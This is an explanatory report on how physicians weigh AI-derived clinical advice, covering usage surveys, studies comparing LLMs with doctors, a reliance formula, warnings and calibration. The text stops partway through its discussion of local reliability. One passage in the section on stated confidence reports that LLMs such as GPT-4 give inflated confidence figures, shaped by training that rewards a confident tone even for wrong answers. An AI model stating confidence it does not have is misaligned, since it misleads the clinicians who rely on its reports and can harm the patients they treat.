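# How physicians should respond to AI-derived clinical information, and why general caution is not enough

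## What AI tells physicians and the advice they get about it

AI-derived clinical information is any diagnosis, risk estimate, alert, summary or treatment suggestion that an AI system produces about a patient, whether the system belongs to the hospital or runs on the patient's own phone. Researchers began building computer programs for diagnosis in the 1950s. The early ones followed rules written by people, and programs that learn from past records came later. By October 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 692 medical devices that use AI or machine learning, 531 of them in radiology, according to the American Medical Association (AMA) report *Future of Health*. The newest type of system is the large language model (LLM), which learns from very large amounts of text and answers questions in free prose. OpenAI's ChatGPT made LLMs widely known.

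All of these count as decision support when they reach a clinician at the point of decision to improve that decision. Most official advice on using them amounts to general caution, advice that applies equally to every output, such as "verify" or "use clinical judgment". How much this advice helps depends on what the outputs contain, which varies a good deal.

### Five outputs for one patient

A hypothetical 71-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after two days of breathlessness. She has heart failure and weak kidneys, and she had a bleeding stomach ulcer last year. Her physician may receive five pieces of AI-derived clinical information within the hour.

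A program in a hospital's record system uses past patients' data to estimate that a patient has a 12% risk of needing intensive care within a day. The estimate doesn't show how many of those past patients had the same mix of illnesses, or which treatment would lower the risk.

Other software analyzes her chest X-ray and draws a box around a small nodule in the lung. The output gives a location and a label but not the reason for her visit, and the nodule may have nothing to do with her breathing.

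The physician then types a summary of the case into an LLM and receives a page of prose with four citations. The answer lists pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, first among the possible diagnoses and recommends a blood thinner. This is the fullest of the outputs, with reasons and alternatives, but it depends on what the physician typed. If he forgot to mention the patient's bleeding ulcer, the recommendation will not reflect it. The answer also usually doesn't include a figure for how often such answers are right.

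Meanwhile a background program checks his notes as he writes them and displays a warning only when it detects a problem. Here it warns that the dose of the blood thinner is too high for her kidneys. OpenAI and the primary-care provider Penda Health have built an assistant of this type. Such a program misses whatever is absent from the notes, so when no warning appears, the physician can't easily tell whether the plan is sound or the notes lacked the fact that would have triggered one.

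Finally, the patient hands over a printout of a chatbot's answer that identifies her heart tablets as the cause and suggests stopping them. The printout may not show what she asked, which details she left out or which model she used, and it can cause disagreement between her and the physician before the examination starts.

A check that works for one of these outputs can fail for another. The physician can check the boxed nodule by looking at it, but he can't check a 12% risk of needing intensive care against one patient's outcome, because neither outcome would prove the figure wrong. A hospital can instead examine the program's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often its statements prove true. If a well-calibrated program gives 12% to a thousand patients, about 120 of them will need intensive care.

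### How many physicians use AI

In its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, the AMA reported that 81% of US physicians use AI in their practices. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* supports a lower figure. Of the 1,692 physicians surveyed in January and February 2026, 72% chose at least one of 17 applications when asked which they had brought into their practice. The AMA reached 81% for "awareness or use" by adding the 9% who did not know which applications their practice offered. The comparable figure for 2023 was 38%, but the AMA has since lengthened the list and added the "uncertain" option, so the surveys do not match exactly.

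More physicians use AI to summarise information than to help with diagnosis. In 2026, 17% reported using it for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. Over the same period, the share using it to summarise medical research and standards of care rose from 13% to 39%. In 2026, 28% also used it to summarise patients' charts. The 17% probably understates how many physicians receive AI-derived information that bears on a decision, since a summary of research on blood thinners can influence what a physician prescribes, just as a suggested diagnosis can.

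Patients' own use of AI is harder for physicians to see. Three in ten physicians believed that most of their patients were probably using AI, while 8% reported that most of their patients had told them they used it. Twenty-nine percent said no patient had ever mentioned it.

### Why physicians cannot simply ignore the outputs

Two large studies from 2026 make it hard to argue that AI systems are usually worse than physicians. If they were, a busy doctor could reasonably disregard them.

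In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Science, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 models on six sets of cases. One set came from ordinary practice and covered 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The o1 model and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) each proposed up to five diagnoses at three moments in the patient's stay. Two other attending physicians scored the lists without knowing which came from the model. The table gives the share of cases in which the list contained the true diagnosis or something very close to it.

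| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First evaluation by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, when the record holds the least information, o1 was right about 9 more patients than the better physician and 13 more than the other. By the time patients were admitted, its lead over the better physician had shrunk to two patients. The scoring was uncertain, since the two raters gave the same score to only 54% of the lists.

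The other five sets consisted of written cases. On 143 diagnostic puzzles from the New England Journal of Medicine, o1-preview, an early version of the model, included the correct diagnosis 78.3% of the time and put it first in 52%. On diagnoses that a physician must not miss at triage, its advantage over doctors was too small to rule out chance. The gap was widest on five cases about what to do next for a patient, where o1-preview had a median score of 89%, against 34% for physicians with conventional resources. The physicians' scores came from an earlier trial. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter on Substack, disputes that the gap is clear evidence of a better model. Its title hints at one reason for doubt, that a scoring sheet that awards points for items mentioned may favour longer lists.

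An earlier version of the paper, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gives the models' release dates as September and December 2024, so both are old by late-2026 standards. The researchers expect newer models to do as well or better. They also stress that the comparison used text alone, without images or the sight of a distressed patient, and that emergency decisions often depend more on where to send a patient and what to do at once than on the exact diagnosis. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, that the paper does not analyse which patients the model gets wrong. Its errors could cluster among the elderly or people with unusual symptoms without showing up in the average.

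In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Nature, 2026), Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues tested MIRA, an LLM-based agent that works through a task step by step with software tools. It runs on GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning. Inside a closed test version of a hospital record system, MIRA questioned a simulated patient by chat, ordered tests, read the results, settled on a diagnosis and prescribed treatment. The simulated patient was a second LLM that drew its answers from a real patient's documented history. Physicians worked through the same 311 cases with the same tools. MIRA reached the right diagnosis in 87.8% of cases, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians, a difference of 30 patients. A mixed group of six physicians, four of them still in training, reached it in 71.1%.

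Some features of the study's design favored MIRA. Every case involved one of eight conditions, and the researchers kept only those in which the emergency department's working diagnosis matched the final one, which excluded many patients whose illness becomes clear only later. The simulated patient spoke more coherently than a frightened person would. The physicians trained and worked in Germany but had to use American records through an interface built for the study. MIRA's accuracy also varied by disease, from 98.6% for appendicitis to 72.4% for pneumonia over the full set of 574 cases. Whether such a system should ever act alone is in dispute, and Ferber and colleagues themselves expect it to be used at first for narrow tasks under a physician's review.

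The two studies are less independent than they look because both used cases from Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital. MIRA's came from a public database of its patients, and the Science study used its emergency cases. A JAMA Network Open study by Rao and colleagues, which tested 21 LLMs on standardised cases, was less favourable. According to a synopsis by the medical reference service epocrates, *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026), the models did relatively well at final diagnosis and management but consistently struggled with differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms.

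That result is hard to reconcile with the Boston figures, though the choice of cases and scoring may explain part of the difference. Still, the emergency data are enough to rule out both ignoring o1 and always following it. At triage, its list of diagnoses was right more often than either doctor's, but it lacked the true diagnosis for 25 of 76 patients.

### Two ways to go wrong, and two kinds of decision

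Over-reliance means following wrong AI advice, which researchers often call automation bias, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. If the 71-year-old woman has pneumonia and her physician treats her for a clot because the LLM listed one first, he has over-relied. If she has a clot and he dismisses the suggestion because chatbots make things up, he has under-relied, and she may be harmed. A rule that makes physicians warier of every output will tend to reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

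Earlier trials, whose scores Brodeur and colleagues reuse, contain hints that physicians both underuse AI advice and defer to it. On six diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, hardly more than the 74% of physicians without it, so they gained little from the model. On five cases about next steps, GPT-4 alone scored 42%, physicians with GPT-4 41% and physicians without it 34%. Xing reads the closeness of the first two scores as a sign that doctors may defer to the model unconsciously. That is possible, but group medians cannot show whether they did. To tell deference from good judgment, researchers need to know what each physician thought before seeing the advice and whether the advice was right.

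The two sets of cases also test different work. Diagnosis is identifying the disease, while management reasoning is deciding what to do for the patient. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) describes management reasoning as balancing treatment decisions and testing strategies while managing risk. Even after correctly diagnosing the woman with the suspected clot, a physician faces the harder question of how to treat her, because a blood thinner that protects her lungs could restart the bleeding in her stomach. MIRA's results show how much performance on the two tasks can differ. Among patients whom both MIRA and the board-certified physicians had diagnosed correctly, MIRA requested 53.5% of the procedures that the patients had actually received, and the physicians requested 38.3%. This is an imperfect measure, because the care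 the hospital gave may not have been the care it should have given, and some procedures followed from events after the first day. Even so, a high diagnostic score is weak evidence that a treatment suggestion is sound.

### What professional bodies tell physicians to do

The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents internal medicine doctors in the US, makes ten recommendations in *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* (Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues, 2024). The American Medical Association (AMA) states its position in *Augmented intelligence in medicine*, using "augmented" to mean that the technology should assist human decisions. The table sorts the instructions about clinical use by whether anyone could later check that they were followed.

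| Instruction | Who has to act | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|
| AI should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' reasoning (ACP) | Physicians, developers | No, it urges care |
| Use must be "aligned with principles of medical ethics" (ACP) | Everyone | No, it urges care |
| Make patients and clinicians aware of likely AI use "when possible" (ACP) | Clinics, physicians | Yes |
| Test tools with users in "diverse real-world clinical contexts" (ACP) | Developers, researchers, regulators | Yes |
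| Draw development data from the populations a tool may serve (ACP) | Developers | Yes |
| Set up ways to report harm from AI (ACP) | Regulators | Yes |
| Train physicians at every level of medical education (ACP) | Schools, hospitals | In part: the ACP asks for training but not for a particular skill |
| Deploy AI in an "ethical, equitable and responsible" manner (AMA) | Developers, health systems | No, it urges care |
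| Make AI use "transparent to both physicians and patients" (AMA) | Developers, health systems | In part: the wording leaves open what to disclose |

Most of the checkable instructions are for developers, regulators and institutions. The only one a physician can carry out with a single patient is disclosure, but telling the woman that an LLM suggested a clot does not help establish whether she has one. The instructions about the physician's own reasoning don't indicate which output to doubt or what to compare it with.

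In fairness, the ACP wrote the recommendations to guide its policy advocacy, and its board approved them in February 2024, before o1 existed. Daneshvar and colleagues also judged it too early to comment on the full scope of generative AI, the class to which LLMs belong. The AMA recognises both over- and under-reliance on AI models, which the glossary of *Future of Health* defines as "reliance bias", but the definition gives physicians no way to notice which error they are making.

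British specialists who commented on the Science paper for the Science Media Centre, speaking as individuals, gave similar advice. Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery in Edinburgh, wanted the systems "used as second-opinion tools rather than replacements for clinicians" and monitored against outcomes that matter to patients. A hospital can schedule and audit this monitoring, but the term "second opinion" leaves open what a physician should do when the two opinions differ. Joseph Alderman, an anaesthetist and AI researcher in Birmingham, advised members of the public to "double check important decisions with trained healthcare professionals". If the woman with the printout follows this advice, her physician has to do the checking.

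A physician may have had little preparation for using AI-derived clinical information. In the AMA's survey, 27% of physicians had received no training in AI, and only 11% of those with some training described it as "a lot". When the AMA asked physicians to choose up to two things that would most help them evaluate or adopt an AI tool, 33% chose clinical evidence for that tool and 25% chose a step-by-step guide to implementing it.

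## Why general caution cannot separate good AI advice from bad

Telling physicians to be careful with AI improves their decisions only if the extra wrong advice they reject outweighs the extra right advice they reject. This depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with them, and on how well they can already tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers can measure both and combine them in a short calculation.

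### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means adopting correct advice when one's own answer is wrong and keeping one's own answer when the advice is wrong. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) measure it by having a person answer a question alone, see the AI's advice and answer again. Comparing the two answers shows whether the person changed their mind after seeing the advice. They also see an ethical reason to record the first answer, since it matters whether a physician gave up the right diagnosis because of the AI or would have missed it anyway.

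Some researchers measure reliance on AI by setting aside the cases in which a person's first answer matches the advice. From the rest, they calculate how often people adopt right advice after a wrong first answer and how often they keep a right first answer when the advice is wrong. A physician who accepts all advice scores 100% on the first measure and zero on the second, and one who ignores the AI scores the reverse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, therefore treats appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

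This method doesn't fit every clinic. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that in many real decisions, people see the AI's advice before forming their own answer. A physician who sees a risk score as soon as he opens the chart has no first answer to record.

### What a warning does to 100 disagreements

Take only the cases in which the physician and the AI disagree and exactly one of them is right. Let p be the share in which the AI is right, a the rate at which the physician adopts right advice, and b the rate at which he adopts wrong advice. The share of disagreements that end correctly is then

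p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

The first product covers right advice that he adopts, and the second covers wrong advice that he turns down.

For illustration, let p be 0.75, a be 0.64 and b be 0.36. These values do not come from a trial. Of 100 disagreements, the AI is right in 75 and the physician in 25. The physician adopts the AI's correct advice in 48 of the 75, gives up his own correct answer in 9 of the 25, and keeps it in the other 16. He therefore ends with the correct answer in 64 of the 100 disagreements.

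Suppose a general warning makes the physician half as willing to adopt any advice. He gives up a correct answer 4.5 fewer times, but he also misses 24 corrections he would otherwise have accepted.

| Physician's behaviour | Right advice adopted (of 75) | Wrong advice adopted (of 25) | Disagreements that end correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 48 | 9 | 64 |
| Warning halves all acceptance | 24 | 4.5 | 44.5 |
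| Only acceptance of wrong advice halves | 48 | 4.5 | 68.5 |
| Always follows the AI | 75 | 25 | 75 |
| Never follows the AI | 0 | 0 | 25 |

More generally, a warning that multiplies both a and b by the same number k, somewhere below 1, changes the share of correct decisions by

−(1 − k) × (p × a − (1 − p) × b)

When k is 0.5, this equals −0.195, which is the drop from 64 to 44.5. A milder warning does less harm, but no warning of this type helps when p × a is larger than (1 − p) × b. The physician gains only by becoming more selective, as in the third row.

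The fourth row shows that always following the AI beats the physician's own judgment in this example. Even if he spotted every piece of wrong advice, he would make only 73 correct decisions, because he would still reject 27 right answers. According to Schemmer and colleagues, a person who can't detect any of the AI's errors should always follow it if it performs better than he does on average, and never if it performs worse. Case-by-case judgment is worthwhile only when the errors have some pattern that he can recognise.

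Schoeffer and colleagues distinguish how much people rely on AI from how well they choose when to rely on it. In one of their examples, an AI is right in seven of ten cases, and a person follows seven of its ten recommendations. Depending on which seven the person follows, as few as four or as many as all ten of the decisions are right. A general warning changes how many recommendations the person follows but doesn't help the person choose which ones.

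### When caution is worth its price

A good argument for caution is that the two mistakes may not be equally harmful. A wrong reversal, in which the physician abandons a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, may hurt the patient more than a missed correction, in which the physician keeps a wrong answer despite the AI's correct one. In the example, the warning prevents 4.5 wrong reversals but causes 24 missed corrections, so it does more good than harm only if a wrong reversal is more than 5.3 times as harmful as a missed correction. This threshold doesn't depend on the strength of the warning, because k changes both counts by the same proportion.

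A ratio that high is plausible when following the AI's suggestion could cause irreversible harm and the physician's own plan leaves time for correction. Suppose the 71-year-old woman with the recent bleeding ulcer has pneumonia, which her physician has correctly diagnosed. If he accepts an LLM's mistaken suggestion that she has a clot and replaces the antibiotics with a blood thinner, she may bleed while the infection spreads. A missed correction might do her little harm if a blood test due that evening would reveal his mistake anyway. But if she does have a large clot and he dismisses the suggestion, she could die before the evening, and the missed correction is the worse error. The harm ratio depends on the decision, so one warning attached to every output can't suit both situations.

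How often the AI is right matters just as much. The table uses the physician's two acceptance rates from the example and shows how low p must be for general caution to be worthwhile.

| Harm of a wrong reversal compared with a missed correction | Caution pays if the AI is right in fewer than |
|---|---|
| Equal | 36% of disagreements |
| Twice as much | 53% |
| Three times | 63% |
| Five times | 74% |
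| Ten times | 85% |

A tool's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how likely it is to be right when it disagrees with a physician. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time, a specialist is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, it is the tool in only 32% of cases, so the specialist has good reason to be wary. For a physician who is right 80% of the time, the figure rises to 69%.

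The Boston emergency cases show why p cannot be calculated from the totals that studies usually publish. At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than the better physician was. That lead is the number of patients for whom only o1 was right minus the number for whom only the physician was. The totals fit 14 and 5, which would make p, o1's share of these patients, 0.74, but they also fit 25 and 16, which would make it 0.61.

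General caution is right for an untested tool. A hospital that has just installed a program and never checked it against its own patients' outcomes does not know whether p is 0.3 or 0.8, and a physician who knows his own record has good reason to prefer his own judgment. This reason for caution weakens as evidence about the tool accumulates, but the advice to be careful usually stays the same.

### Whether people respond to warnings this way

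The calculation so far assumes that a warning lowers acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same proportion. Defenders of caution can fairly object that verifying is different, because a physician who verifies advice should catch the errors and keep the rest.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested this type of warning on 400 online workers in the US, who were not clinicians. Each participant answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars from photographs. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it deliberately wrong, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might lack complete information about the person's situation.

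In the table below, the first two columns of figures show how often people adopted advice without and with the reminder. The last two show the change in correct decisions per 100 disagreements, calculated by putting these rates into the formula.

| Task and what counts as adopting the advice | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | Change if p is 0.5 | Change if p is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
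| Logic question: switched to the AI's answer | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% | +8.5 | +6.8 |
| Bean jar: moved more than halfway to the AI's number | 80% → 74% | 61% → 53% | +1.0 | −2.5 |
| Bean jar: moved almost all the way | 47% → 39% | 32% → 21% | +1.5 | −3.3 |

On the logic questions, then, the reminder mainly reduced acceptance of wrong advice, as its defenders hope, so the assumption of a uniform k fails there. On the bean jars, it also reduced acceptance of right advice, so it would do harm if the AI were usually right. One possible reason is that participants could check a logical argument by rereading it, but could not check a bean count because the beans in the middle of the jar were hidden. A physician given a 12% risk estimate is more like a participant judging the bean jar.

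The good result is also fragile. None of the changes in acceptance of right advice was large enough to rule out chance. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio of right to wrong acceptance under each of three interventions with the ratio under plain advice, once for the logic questions and three times for the jars. Only one of the twelve comparisons reached statistical significance, at p = .04 (a 4% probability of such a result by chance). On the logic questions, they also counted advice as "wrong advice" when the participant's own answer was wrong too. Rejecting such advice gains nothing, so the first row of the table overstates the reminder's benefit. Final accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups.

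The participants also did not see the reminder for long enough to get used to it. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect over time, as hospital alarms do when staff hear too many of them. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes the same habituation to disclaimers that appear on every output regardless of topic or risk. It also suggests that users may take a sentence such as "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

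Other additions to AI advice have moved both rates together. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 people sorted images with AI help. When the advice came with explanations and confidence scores, people kept more of their own correct answers but adopted less of the AI's correct advice, the same trade-off as in the formula. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations had the opposite effect, like a k slightly above 1. Appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the explanations' effect on acceptance did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. People may have followed the AI slightly more often without getting better at spotting its errors.

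### Physicians with training in AI

Teaching physicians about the strengths and weaknesses of AI is a more serious measure than a disclaimer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

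Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

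Three assessors scored each physician's list of possible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, and proposed next steps, without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% of cases with planted errors.

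The errors affected these physicians despite their training. The averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the physicians did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the adjusted gap on the altered ones was about 28 points.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias, but their design can't show how much of it that bias explains. One group had six correct recommendations and the other had three, so some of the gap may come from having less correct advice. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects. The researchers also didn't ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice, so a and b can't be estimated from the trial.

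It also cannot show what the training achieved, since everyone had taken the course. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a randomised trial with 60 physicians, has the same problem because all of them had AI training. Recent work cited in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that LLMs may be more helpful to physicians who also receive such training. That could be true even if training only raised a, by making physicians more willing to use good advice, and did not lower b. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits and then worked with a chatbot. To measure what training adds, researchers would have to assign it at random and then give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice.

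Clinical experience might seem to protect physicians better than a course does. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

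| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Real products may make less frequent and less obvious errors than this simulated one.

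Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice raised their chance of an accurate decision tenfold (probably the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot grow tenfold). Wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. The review also reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. Advice to verify is then least effective in complicated cases, where physicians would most need it. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, also warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently.

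### Trust in AI that shows its work

If checking is difficult, one remedy is to make the AI's work visible. MIRA is an agentic system, and some systems of this type display each step they take with tools such as literature searches, calculators and image analysis. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked three physicians to assess answers to 315 exam-style cases that each required an image. The answers came from OpenAI's o3 with its tools, o3 without tools, and GPT-4o. The researchers collected the answers in June 2025, so the models are old by now.

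In one case, a young woman with asthma had a racing heart. The model without tools recommended adenosine, the standard drug. The version with tools worked in steps a physician could follow: it identified the asthma, searched the guidelines, found that adenosine could dangerously narrow her airways, and switched to verapamil, the correct answer.

Physicians ranked the three final answers for each case, and Yan and colleagues counted an answer as trusted only if it came first. For o3 with tools, they report over-reliance of 23.9%, which is the share of wrong answers that physicians ranked first, and aversion of 4.6%, which is the share of right answers that they ranked second or third. The first percentage is out of about 205 wrong answers and the second is out of about 110 right ones, since o3 with tools was right in only 34.9% of the cases.

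| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | about 205 | about 245 |
| Ranked first although wrong (over-reliance) | 49 (23.9%) | 67 (27.4%) |
| Right answers | about 110 | about 70 |
| Not ranked first although right (aversion) | 5 (4.6%) | 37 (52.9%) |

Visible tool use was associated with much less aversion and only slightly less over-reliance. But it would be a mistake to use these figures as a and b in the formula. The physicians had to rank one of the three answers first in every case, so when all three were wrong, one still counted as over-reliance. When both versions of o3 were right, at least one had to count as aversion, which probably explains part of the 52.9%. The physicians also gave no diagnosis of their own beforehand, so their first choice shows which answer they preferred but not whether it would have changed their minds.

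The physicians preferred the displayed reasoning of o3 with tools in 265 of the 315 cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines. Only about 110 answers were right in total, so at least 155 of the preferred lines of reasoning must have led to a wrong answer. Yan and colleagues conclude that transparency alone does not remove the risk of automation bias. A second LLM scored the answers and may have made errors.

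### A warning that changes with the case

A warning could satisfy the formula if it appeared mainly beside wrong advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. As in the earlier trial, the physicians could consult an LLM, this time the newer ChatGPT-5.1, on six cases, three of which contained planted errors.

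Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light. The rating was the average from three LLMs of different families, on the reasoning that separate models are less likely to share one model's overconfidence. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual benchmark accuracy.

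Physicians with these signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the gain could be small. AI training can't explain the difference, because the physicians without the signals had it too.

The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so on its own it works like a general warning or a general encouragement. The coloured light, however, can lower acceptance of wrong advice without lowering acceptance of correct advice. Since the physicians received both together, the trial can't show which of them helped. An average over six cases also can't show whether some physicians rejected correct recommendations because of a red light. That risk would grow in ordinary use, where a good tool is wrong in far fewer than half of its answers, so a larger share of the red lights would fall on correct advice.

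## Judging how reliable a tool is for the patient at hand

The coloured light in Qazi and colleagues' second trial showed physicians how far to trust a particular answer. Many tools instead come with a single accuracy figure, calculated across all the patients in a test. Such a tool may do much better or much worse than that figure on patients like the one the physician is treating.

### What an overall accuracy figure leaves out

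Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic tool on 700 patients and finds it right for 630 of them, or 90%. The tool might be right for 570 of the 600 patients with one illness (95%) but only 60 of the 100 with several (60%). The 71-year-old woman with heart failure, weak kidneys and a recent ulcer is in the second group, so a physician who relies on the 90% figure would overestimate how reliable the tool is for her.

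How common a disease is matters as much as the mix of patients. An alert might have a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it fires for 80% of patients who have the disease, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it doesn't fire for 90% of those who don't have it. The table shows the alert's results for 1,000 patients in two settings.

| | 2% have the disease | 20% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 16 | 160 |
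| False alerts | 98 | 80 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 14% | 67% |
| Patients with the disease but no alert | 4 | 40 |
| Overall accuracy | 89.8% | 88.0% |

Overall accuracy is slightly higher in the setting where six out of seven alerts are false. A program that never issued an alert would be 98% accurate there, even though it would miss every case.

A physician can adjust for this with a short calculation. Dividing the sensitivity by the false-alarm rate (0.80 by 0.10) gives 8, so an alert multiplies the odds of disease by eight. Odds of 1 to 49 (a 2% chance) become 8 to 49 (14%). If he already thinks a patient has a 20% chance of the disease, odds of 1 to 4 become 8 to 4 (67%). The calculation works only if the sensitivity and specificity hold for patients like his, and the 700-patient example shows why they may not.

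Tools in wide use can fall well short of the figures in this example. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the Epic Sepsis Model at a large academic centre. Hundreds of US hospitals had deployed the model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the test, it caught only a third of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. At those rates, an alert did not quite double a patient's chance of having sepsis.

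### Calibrated probabilities

One remedy is to show a confidence percentage beside each answer, but these percentages can be unreliable. Software can compute them in several ways. A random forest, which consists of many small decision trees, can use the share of trees that vote for the answer. A neural network usually converts the signals in its last layer into probabilities. Neither method guarantees that answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Many deep-learning models produce poorly calibrated scores, according to *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024).

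Developers can check and correct a tool's stated confidence using past cases with known outcomes. They group the tool's answers by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right. If answers given with 90% confidence were right only 75% of the time, the software can display 75% for such answers in future.

Physicians can't infer calibration from the figure studies report most often, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1 and a random ranking 0.5; the Epic model's was 0.63. Halving every probability a model gives wouldn't change its AUC, because the patients would stay in the same order. Abdelqader and colleagues consider calibration at least as important as the AUC and often neglected.

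A tool can be well calibrated on average but overconfident for some groups of patients. If the tool in the first example had given 90% confidence to each of its 700 answers, it would be perfectly calibrated overall, since 630 were right. But it would be overconfident by 30 percentage points for the patients with several illnesses.

Calibration can also fail when a tool is used in a new setting. If a developer calibrates the table's alert on a population where 20% of patients have the disease, the software will show a 67% probability of disease when the alert fires. In a clinic where 2% have the disease, it will still show 67%, but the correct figure is 14%. Abdelqader and colleagues warn of this problem for models developed on patients referred to specialist hospitals and then used in primary care.

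### Why an LLM's stated confidence is a weak guide

When a physician asks an LLM how sure it is, the reply "95%" is usually more generated text and need not come from a count of votes or from past cases. tianpan.co's *The Confidence Score Your Users Learned to Ignore* (2026), a blog post for software developers, gives two second-hand figures for GPT-4. In one study, the model attached its highest possible confidence to 87% of its answers, including many wrong ones. Its stated confidence was also only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.63, where 0.5 is chance.

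The post attributes the problem to training in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce what they prefer. People tend to prefer a confident tone, so the training rewards it even when the answer is wrong.

These figures are weak evidence about medicine, because they come from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and not from clinical cases. Newer models may also do better. But anyone who wants a physician to use a model's percentage must show that it is reliable. Until someone has compared the model's stated confidence with its accuracy on cases like the physician's, the physician has no reason to treat "95%" as an actual probability.

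Asking a model the same question several times and counting how often its answers agree avoids relying on the model's own estimate of its reliability. This reveals answers that change between attempts, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

### Reliability on similar past cases

Local reliability is how often a tool has been right on past cases similar to the present one. For the woman in the emergency department, it would be closer to 60% than to 90%.

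Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, used a second model to estimate how accurate an AI was for people similar to the person being assessed. Their main model, a random forest, predicted whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. The researchers then trained a single decision tree on the same people to predict whether the main model would be right or wrong about each of them. The tree grouped people by characteristics such as age, education and working hours. For each group, the researchers calculated the share of the main model's predictions that were correct and displayed this as the AI's accuracy for similar individuals.

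The second model, a decision tree, also makes mistakes. It correctly identified whether the main model's predictions were right or wrong only 66% of the time, on data with equal numbers of each, where guessing would have scored 50%.

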